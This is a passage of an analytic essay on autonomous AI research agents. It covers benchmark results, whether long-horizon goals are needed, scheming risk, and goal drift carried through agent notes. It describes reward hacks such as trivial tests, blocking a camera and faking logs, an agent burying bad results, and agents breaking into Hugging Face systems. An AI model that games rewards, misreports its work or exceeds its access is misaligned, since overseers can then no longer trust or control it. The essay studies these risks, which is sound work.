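In a similar experiment in that paper, agents had six days to answer research questions taken from two papers. Those papers' authors graded the results as if they were conference submissions. The agents could do the engineering but were poor at judging when they had adequately solved the problem, and their work fell short of a top conference's standard. Two-thirds of the people surveyed thought that limits in the software around the model might explain a failed run, so the failures can't be attributed to the model alone.

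Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents much shorter projects in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* In their system, ResearchArena, each agent had to choose a question in one of 13 areas of computer science, run experiments and write a paper. Projects took an average of 4 to 13 hours, depending on the agent. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

| Agent | Experiments too small to support the claims | Planned work missing | Reported results don't match the files |
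|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 26% | 18% | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 41% | 21% | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 82% | 33% | 77% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a shortage of computing power was limiting Codex. They had it repeat its projects in the eight areas that needed a GPU, this time on much faster hardware. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the limit was experiment design rather than compute.

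The result supports only the narrower conclusion that Codex didn't make good use of extra compute. A better researcher might have. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper and often called them pilot studies, so it may have just run the same small studies faster. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed saw compute as their main constraint. These findings can both be true, because compute limits researchers who have more good experiments to run than machines to run them on.

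### A year in a simulated greenhouse

Slow experiments give an agent more time to think but fewer chances to correct itself. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates a greenhouse site with four compartments, where a crop takes 180 days to grow. An agent has one year to find good growing conditions. For each crop it chooses six settings, such as the day temperature and the hours of artificial light, and it can't change them after planting. At the end it recommends one combination of settings, and its score is the money per square meter that combination would make in three other years' weather.

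Ding and Feng tested three inexpensive models on 48 sites. The agents could see their last six turns and a notebook of at most 2,000 characters, much like the memory in *Deep Researcher Agent*. After the first planting, the researchers split each campaign into two copies. The agent could read measurements while the crops grew in one copy, but saw only the totals at harvest in the other.

The measurements made no difference. In at least 94% of the campaigns that had them, the agent planted a first batch, waited for the harvest, then planted a second. It could instead have left a compartment empty and planted it in midseason, after seeing how the first crops were doing. In effect, the agents reduced a year of work to about three judgments: what to plant first, what to plant next and what to recommend.

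Waiting seems to have done little harm to the agents' results, so this isn't clearly a failure to use evidence. Ding and Feng also ran a standard numerical search method that did plant two compartments in midseason based on the measurements, and the measurements didn't improve its results either.

The agents' recommendations earned between €28.02 and €29.62 per square meter, compared with €33.62 for the numerical method and €29.34 for a standard grower's setting, which required no experiments. To find out why the agents trailed the numerical method, Ding and Feng gave the evidence from one method's campaign to another method and asked for a new recommendation. No model did significantly better or worse than the method that had collected the evidence. Even using the numerical method to interpret the agents' results would have closed only a small part of the gap. The agents had interpreted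 their results reasonably well, but they had started in poor places and chosen unhelpful trials.

A worse starting point accounted for about 70% of the DeepSeek model's gap, while smaller gains during the year accounted for about 75% of GLM's.

The comparison is also unfair to the agents, as Ding and Feng acknowledge. The numerical method started from the grower's setting and used a statistical model fitted to 788 earlier simulated crops. In a pilot, an earlier version without that knowledge scored €7.30 below the grower's setting. So some of what looks like poor judgment is missing specialist knowledge, which a short brief could supply. Stronger models might also do better.

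### Forgetting, a greedy rule or poor judgment

The Dublin plateau has three plausible explanations. The agent may have forgotten what it had learned. The rule of keeping or discarding each change may have trapped it. Or the agent may have been poor at deciding what was worth trying, in which case longer sessions wouldn't help.

Forgetting explains the least. The agent wasn't strictly a short-horizon agent. It ended its turn after each submission, but its process stayed open and the same conversation continued when the job finished, so it had to reread the log only after a long pause or a reset. The list of hypotheses shows two clear repeats during the 29-hypothesis plateau, an earlier change to the network's depth and an earlier way of dividing up the image, so perfect memory might have saved two runs. At Amazon, forgetting did more harm, but the agent had been told to follow the file containing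 the prohibition it ignored.

Stored lessons help an automated research system only if it acts on them. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026), which examines how such systems lose what they learn, warns that a system "can restate a failure without changing the next plan". The Dublin agent's unused advice to itself and the six repeated tests at Amazon are both examples. A harness can address this problem by turning some lessons into checks that block a launch, as Fan and colleagues' launcher does with repeated recipes.

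Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the rule that the agent keeps a change only if it beats the champion. This rule makes the search greedy, meaning that it takes immediate improvements and can't accept a short-term loss. Suppose two changes lower accuracy by 0.3 and 0.2 points on their own but raise it by 0.5 together. The agent tests and discards each one, so it never tries the combination. It also can't keep a second design that is slightly worse now but has more room to improve.

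This argument is sound within limits, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Safdar and Saadeldin point to the jump in code changes after the first phase as a sign that the workflow shaped the agent's behavior, but the agent's tools and instructions changed at that point, while the keep-or-discard rule did not. The rule also allows bold proposals, though it requires each one to succeed on its first test. They themselves attribute the agent's caution after failures and its preference for familiar papers to the model. They present how they divide the blame between the workflow and the model as a hypothesis, and it rests on ratings from one run, with no comparison run under a different rule.

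Other studies give the rule some support. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the value of exploring many different directions. But agents can also explore narrowly for reasons unrelated to a keep-or-discard rule. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested 18 models on a scored training task for up to eight days at a time. It suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had few new ideas because they concentrated on other people's submissions. In Dublin, access to other people's work seemed to have the opposite effect.

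*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that narrowed its options before running any experiment. The agent settled on its own framing of a question and chose a physics-based model. It considered a data-based approach but dismissed it at the planning stage. Neither forgetting nor a search rule could have caused this, because there was nothing yet to forget or discard.

Poor research judgment fits the widest range of cases. Agents chose weak trials in SlowLab, where the chain had about three steps, and designed experiments that were too small in ResearchArena, where a project took hours. In InnovationEval, an agent abandoned a method that worked. But these studies used different models and tasks, and "judgment" is broad enough to cover almost any failure. The Dublin agent could tell that it should change direction, and the agent at Amazon noticed a gap in the data that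 nobody had mentioned. The Criticizer's success suggests that a model may give better strategic advice when it isn't also asked for the next experiment.

On the present evidence, poor judgment about what to try is probably the main cause. The greedy rule probably prolonged the Dublin plateau. Longer sessions address only forgetting, which played a small part.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

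Repeating the whole ten-week project under different conditions would be expensive, and the runs would soon diverge. It would be cheaper to use SlowLab's method of splitting a single project into branches. In the Dublin project, the champion after hypothesis 30, with 95.10% accuracy, would be an ideal starting point because the next 12 hypotheses all failed, even though the later phase shows that at least 1.5 more percentage points were available.

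Each branch would begin with the same code, log and tools, including access to papers, and would test 12 more hypotheses. The branches would differ in three ways:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Short notes and a new session for each hypothesis | The full history in one continuous session |
| Search rule | One champion, keep or discard | Three champions, with freedom to combine rejected changes |
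| Who chooses | The agent | A human expert with the same information |

There are eight set-ups, one for each combination of short notes or full history, one champion or three, and the agent or the expert choosing. If forgetting is the problem, branches with the full history should do better even when the agent chooses and there is only one champion. If the one-champion rule is the problem, having three champions should help an agent that has only short notes. If the agent's judgment is the problem, the expert should do better with one champion and short notes, and neither the full history nor three champions should help the agent much.

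Ten repeats of each set-up would give 80 branches. At 2.5 hours per run, these would take about 2,400 GPU-hours, roughly what the original project used, and the branches could all run at the same time. The expert would make 480 choices, or about 80 hours of work at ten minutes each. Every comparison would use all 80 branches, 40 on each side. If the final accuracy of similar branches had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the experiment would usually detect an effect of about 0.2 points.

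The final score for each branch should come from new training runs with new random seeds. Otherwise a branch could win by keeping its luckiest checkpoint, as Fable 5 tried to do. It would also help to record how often each agent writes that it should change direction and how often it then does so. If agents with the full history write this and ignore it as often as the other agents do, the problem is not a lack of memory.

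## Whether anything must hold a goal for days

Forgetting caused only a small part of the trouble in those long projects, so one unbroken session probably wouldn't have fixed them. A long experiment might still need something else to last, such as an agent's goal of getting a result that won't arrive until next week, and that would matter for safety. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own training. He estimates about a 25% chance that it would scheme if developers trained it by standard methods on varied long-horizon tasks, and says that training on shorter tasks might lower the risk.

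### Four things people call a long-term goal

| Kind of goal | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An aim in the agent's context | The context window | Until the session ends |
| An aim in a written brief | A file that each session reads | Until someone edits the file |
| A condition in the harness | Software that restarts work until the condition holds | Until the work is complete or the budget runs out |
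| A trained disposition to care about outcomes after the session ends | The model's weights | Through every session, until someone retrains the model |

In the invented example of a run that starts on Monday and gets a fresh session on Thursday, no language model works on the project in between. The brief and the notes preserve the aim, and the harness starts the new session. The agent then must keep the aim in its context for about five minutes. The project would stall if any of these failed, but it doesn't depend on whether the model had Thursday's score as a goal on Monday.

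The notes are a possible exception because they benefit only later sessions. An agent that cared only about its own session would have no reason of its own to write them well. But people can check the notes on the day the agent writes them, and a harness can keep a session open until every field has an entry. Developers can also reward clear notes in training without waiting to see how a later session uses them.

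The harness can make an agent look more persistent than it would be on its own. Fan and colleagues built their tuning system on "persistent goal", a feature of coding tools such as Claude Code that keeps one task active over many turns. If the agent tries to stop early, a script blocks it until the campaign has used up its budget or the agent has recorded evidence for stopping. If the agent tries to ask the user a question, another script sends it an instruction to take the default and write down the assumption. The persistence comes from ordinary code that an operator can delete.

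Today's models already have some trained concern for later outcomes. Carlsmith points out that a lab training a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The practical question is whether research requires more than this, such as a drive to see a project succeed.

A model that works only in short sessions may still hold a goal for days. The relevant period is the training episode, which Carlsmith defines roughly as the period over which training pushes a model to improve its results. If a developer rewards Monday's session according to Thursday's score, the episode runs until Thursday.

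### The argument that short tasks are enough

Carlsmith expects companies to want AI systems that pursue distant results, such as the highest possible profit a year from now. He argues that much alignment research can do without them:

1. Much of the work consists of short tasks whose output people can check with help from other AI systems. Examples include writing research papers, running brief experiments, finding bugs in code and testing a system's security.
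2. Checking is often easier than inventing. People may recognize a good next step toward a distant end even if they couldn't have thought of it.
3. If people reward a system only for good next steps, its best way to earn reward is to keep proposing them.
4. The steps can add up to a result that people couldn't have planned, although the system never cared about that result.

Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes a plan, then further steps as circumstances change, and cares only about the reward for each proposal. If the person can tell which proposals are good, and the system isn't powerful enough to take control of the rewards, the person may make the billion dollars even though the system never wanted that outcome. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such a system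 as "a succession of distinct agents", each concerned with a very short time.

An agent that starts fresh for each experiment fits that description almost literally. If the 84-run project were done one run at a time, a separate session could make each of the 85 judgments, and a person could review each one.

### Where the argument could fail

Some steps may be impossible to check. Carlsmith mentions controllable nanotechnology, which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses as an example of what safety might require. Carlsmith replies that if a system can fool its overseers into rewarding plans that won't work, they will get attractive plans that fail, not plans for taking power. That difference is real, but attractive failures waste a lot of research effort, as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study found. Checking can also be slow. A proposal for a two-week run may look good today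 and prove useless in two weeks, so the overseer has to either wait for the outcome or base the reward on a forecast.

Developers may also be unable to produce a system that has only short-term aims. A model that aims to gain power later has a reason to perform well in training, so many different long-term aims could produce the same scores as the short-term aim the developers intended. Carlsmith takes this seriously but thinks training can also discourage scheming. Scheming requires extra reasoning, which may hurt performance, and developers can make it hurt more by putting models under time pressure. They can also train a model on inputs designed to expose bad aims before it understands its situation well enough to hide them.

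Even if developers succeed, someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. Carlsmith agrees, and cites Yudkowsky's remark that a planner is one line of code away from something frightening. A harness is that kind of code, since it makes a model that works for an hour part of a system that pursues a goal for weeks. Carlsmith answers that a tool someone could misuse is different from a system with dangerous aims of its own. This answer holds only while the person who controls the harness and the brief has acceptable aims.

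Training directly on long-term outcomes might produce better researchers. Carlsmith considers this a fair concern and thinks people may train such systems anyway. One obstacle is the compute and time required. Running 10,000 complete attempts at the 84-run project would take about 3.4 million processor-hours, roughly 15 times what SmolLM3 took to train, and each attempt would take two weeks to give its final reward. Shorter or simulated projects would need much less compute, but skills learned on them would have to transfer to real projects.

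### Short-term and long-term AI

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make a broader case for short-term systems. They distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that nobody can judge confidently until someone carries them out. They use "long-term" to mean planning over years, among many other people and organizations. A two-week experiment that ends in a score is short-term by this definition.

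One thought experiment compares two competing firms. A human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers runs the first, and AI runs the second entirely. The comparison is meant to show that people could lose control to a long-term AI only if it could beat people helped by short-term AI, which is much harder than beating people alone.

They doubt that long-term AI would have that advantage, partly because prediction gets harder further into the future. Beyond some point, a sophisticated weather model does no better than a simple rule, and they expect the same of business and politics. Long-term skill is also hard to train. If any action can lead to a dead end, the chance that a long sequence earns a reward falls exponentially with its length. With a 10% risk of a dead end at each judgment, only about one project in 7,800 would get through 85 judgments.

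The evidence from human careers is weaker. On Swedish army cognitive tests, chief executives of large firms averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-term jobs depend less on raw ability. But in the same data, the average rises from 5.8 for chief executives of the smallest firms to 6.7 for those of the largest, so ability may matter in long-term jobs too.

It is also doubtful that science belongs on the short-term side. A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Hamilton outlined a possible proof, but its usefulness wasn't obvious until Perelman completed it, so nobody could have reliably graded Hamilton's early steps when he took them.

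Some alignment researchers argue that real research needs an agent that keeps learning and builds up an understanding of a problem over a long period. They think any such agent would already raise the alignment problems that people hoped to use it to study. Others reply that an agent with narrow skills could still help a great deal, for example by quickly writing code for experiments that people design.

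Both can be right, depending on how much of the work is routine. If agents did 80% of a field's work instantly, the field would speed up at most fivefold, because people would still have to do the other 20% at the old pace. If routine experiments make up only half the work, the limit is twofold.

But a system can keep learning for a long time without having goals for the distant future. A spam filter that retrains every night can improve for years, even if each update rewards it only for sorting recent mail correctly. Agents can also learn to some extent through notes, as the chains of agents did in Liu's hidden-rule worlds. If research requires understanding that won't fit in notes, an agent may need a longer memory or regular retraining, but neither requires rewarding it for results months away.

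### How correcting mistakes can lengthen a goal

Barak and Edelman expect short-term training to produce mostly short-term behavior. Their example is a language model trained to predict the next word. A model with the goal of making its whole output as predictable as possible could write "blah" over and over, since the predictions would be nearly perfect after a few bad ones at the start. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately.

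A reply to the essay, *Mechanism 1*, describes how developers could accidentally give a model longer-term goals. Suppose a company wants an AI system to write good code. The company can judge the code by reading it, or run it and reward good results in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, but rewarding the results also rewards a system that hides errors or fakes the logs. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering and adds those cases to the training data as behavior to avoid.

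The new training might produce a system that doesn't tamper, or one that avoids only the tampering that someone would eventually discover. The second kind of system needs goals that extend to what happens weeks after its task. In the reply's example, 95% of systems have short-term goals and tamper, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now. Removing the systems that misbehave would leave the 5%. The reply's author makes a "wild" guess that there is a 40% chance of tampering becoming a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the methods of the time.

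In the discussion that followed, one of the essay's authors objected that companies would have to ignore a problem that was hurting them. A firm that uses a dishonest system bears much of the harm, as it would with a dishonest employee, and some of the tampering would come to light. Another participant answered that companies might adopt a cheap fix that hides the visible failures and leaves society with the larger risk, as the overuse of antibiotics does. The reply's author thought a careful company could probably test which kind of system it had trained.

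Research agents could easily end up in this position. In the August study at Anthropic, a later review found that agents had resubmitted unchanged methods, hoping to score better by chance. If a developer used such reviews as training data, the training episode would last from the session until the review, perhaps without anyone intending this.

### Whether sessions joined by notes are one agent

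Barak and Edelman define an agent as having a goal if pursuing that goal is, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of what the agent did. Under this definition, a series of sessions that spends two weeks improving a model's arithmetic has a two-week goal, wherever the goal is stored. Treating the series as one agent makes sense for predicting what it will do. But the definition leaves open what happens if someone changes the goal, which depends on where the goal is stored.

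#### A person rewrites the brief

If the goal exists only in the brief, the next session should adopt a new goal as soon as the brief changes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested something close to this with a simulated investment fund. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, the researchers changed the goal in its standing instructions to minimizing emissions, but left the history of its earlier actions in its context.

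The GPT and Gemini models switched goals reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while a version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually succeeded. The models had been told to pursue profit and had done so for only 15 steps, so a record of past behavior can apparently keep a model pursuing an old goal without special training. People who change a model's goal should also remove the old notes or mark them as belonging to a finished project.

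*Layered Mutability* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind of leftover. The experimenter edits an agent's instructions, lets memory build up, then restores the original instructions and keeps the memory. The measure is the remaining change in behavior divided by the change before the restoration. Zero means restoring the instructions undid everything, and one means it undid nothing. The pilot had no condition that restored the instructions and cleared the memory, so it couldn't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of having extra text in the context.

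#### The agent may edit the brief

If the agent can edit the aim, as Mishra-Sharma's can, each session starts with the aim as the previous session left it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge can drift as an agent repeatedly summarizes it and loses detail, and how biases that build up in memory can pull the agent's behavior away from its original instructions.

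If each session rewrites the brief for the next, "improve arithmetic without harming reading" could become "improve arithmetic", and later "raise the arithmetic score", without any agent deciding to change the project. Even if the chance of losing the condition is small at each rewrite, the overall risk grows with the number of rewrites, as it does for errors in a long chain of judgments. An agent that rereads the original each time avoids this, so it is safer to let agents edit the lessons in a brief but not the aim.

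Agents can also inherit drift from earlier agents. When Menon and colleagues put recent models under pressure to abandon the profit goal, the models held to it almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test that required a change of goal partway through, only GPT-5.1 reliably made a full recovery within ten steps.

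Many of the models that failed the longer test had identified the right goal. They invested new money correctly but didn't sell the holdings they had inherited. The Dublin agent made a similar mistake with the settings it carried over from a smaller model.

An earlier study, *Technical Report* (2025), found that this kind of drift comes more from imitating patterns in the context than from the context's length. Filling the context with one repeated token caused less drift than keeping the user's messages and replacing the agent's replies with random sentences. A short brief might therefore pass on less drift than a long transcript of mistakes. Menon and colleagues gave the new agents the transcript, so their results can't confirm this. The effect also differed in a simulated emergency room.

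#### The notes carry an aim that nobody assigned

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, prompted models toward a harmful or unwelcome action that they couldn't take in their current session. In a later session, an agent received ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and the first agent's notes. Across ten models and 20 scenarios, the later agent took the action in 58% of runs if the first agent's prompt had stated the goal, and in 18% if it had described only values. The later agent never took the action when the first agent had ordinary instructions.

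Some of these aims lasted a long time. For ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the last. The notes grew substantially in eight of them. In five of those eight, the notes stayed about as effective as at the start, including one case where they led an agent to report a success and bury the bad results. In the other three, which had the most harmful aims, the notes became less effective. In two of those three, an agent in an intervening session flagged the aim as suspicious.

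The percentages don't estimate how often ordinary agents would do this, because Das and colleagues searched for prompts that produced it. But the experiment does show that a system can pursue an aim across many sessions even when the later agents had no such aim of their own. Das and colleagues cite a similar case from outside a designed experiment, the July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Agents in separate runs had left notes on an improvised message board, and later agents read and built on them.

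An aim in the notes is easier to examine than one in the weights. People can delete every mention of it, start a new session and see whether it returns. If it doesn't, it depended on the notes; otherwise it must have another cause, such as the model's training, the brief or a file that nobody checked. Reading the notes is only a partial defense, though. Having another language model screen each note before storage reduced the unwanted action from 58% of runs to 27%.

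### Rewarding a step before anyone knows its outcome

Developers who want to avoid training on distant outcomes need another way to teach an agent which steps are useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each step according to an overseer's forecast. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, meaning that the training is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead. For step *i*, the two methods train an agent to choose the action that maximizes:

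- Ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ᵢ + the expected sum of all later rewards
- MONA: *r*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward and *f*ᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer must not base the forecast on what happens after the action. This rule restricts only training, so the agent can still read the results of earlier experiments before it chooses the next one.

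MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. Suppose an agent chooses an easy test on the first day of a project, so that every later model scores well. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the final score would reward that choice. MONA rewards it only if the overseer thinks the test is good.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three small settings:

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | What MONA taught |
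|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests that poor code can pass | Write more useful tests, and code that did better on hidden ones |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide clues to nationality in the wording | Decide without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and collect the reward twice | Push one box in |

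In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent given ordinary training therefore scored higher by breaking the rule. The MONA agent got roughly the best score possible without breaking it. The first two tasks had only two steps each, and the third was a toy grid, so none resembles a research project lasting weeks.

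The forecast has to be made without carrying out the later steps. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model complete the loan task and used its result as the approval, the hidden clues came back. A developer would have the same problem if they trained a research agent by running each proposal to the end of the project and rewarding the final score.

MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits in one step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers to a test, and it doesn't remove bad habits that a model learned in other training. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately. The method limits the number of steps a reward can span, regardless of how many days they take, so a two-week run between two judgments doesn't make the training any more long-term.

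The drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, so an overseer would probably have given it a low forecast. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacks people can still mostly detect and fix.

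In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested a less reliable overseer by replacing MONA's exact forecasts with those of a trained classifier. In published results on the camera task, ordinary training produced the hack 91.5% of the time, while MONA with exact forecasts produced no hacks and got the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath's best version with the classifier also produced no hacks, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Much of the drop may come from too little training, because that run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

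Forecasts may be the hardest part to get right in machine-learning research. In the August study at Anthropic, even experienced researchers proposed some ideas that scored zero, though partly because the scoring rule was strict. Overseers who misjudged proposals would teach an agent to propose experiments that only look promising. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could put more effort into their forecasts, for example by using prediction markets or commissioning whole research projects. Chen and colleagues want to train models to predict whether a method will work. These could also help, as long as the agent doesn't learn to write proposals that exploit the models' mistakes.
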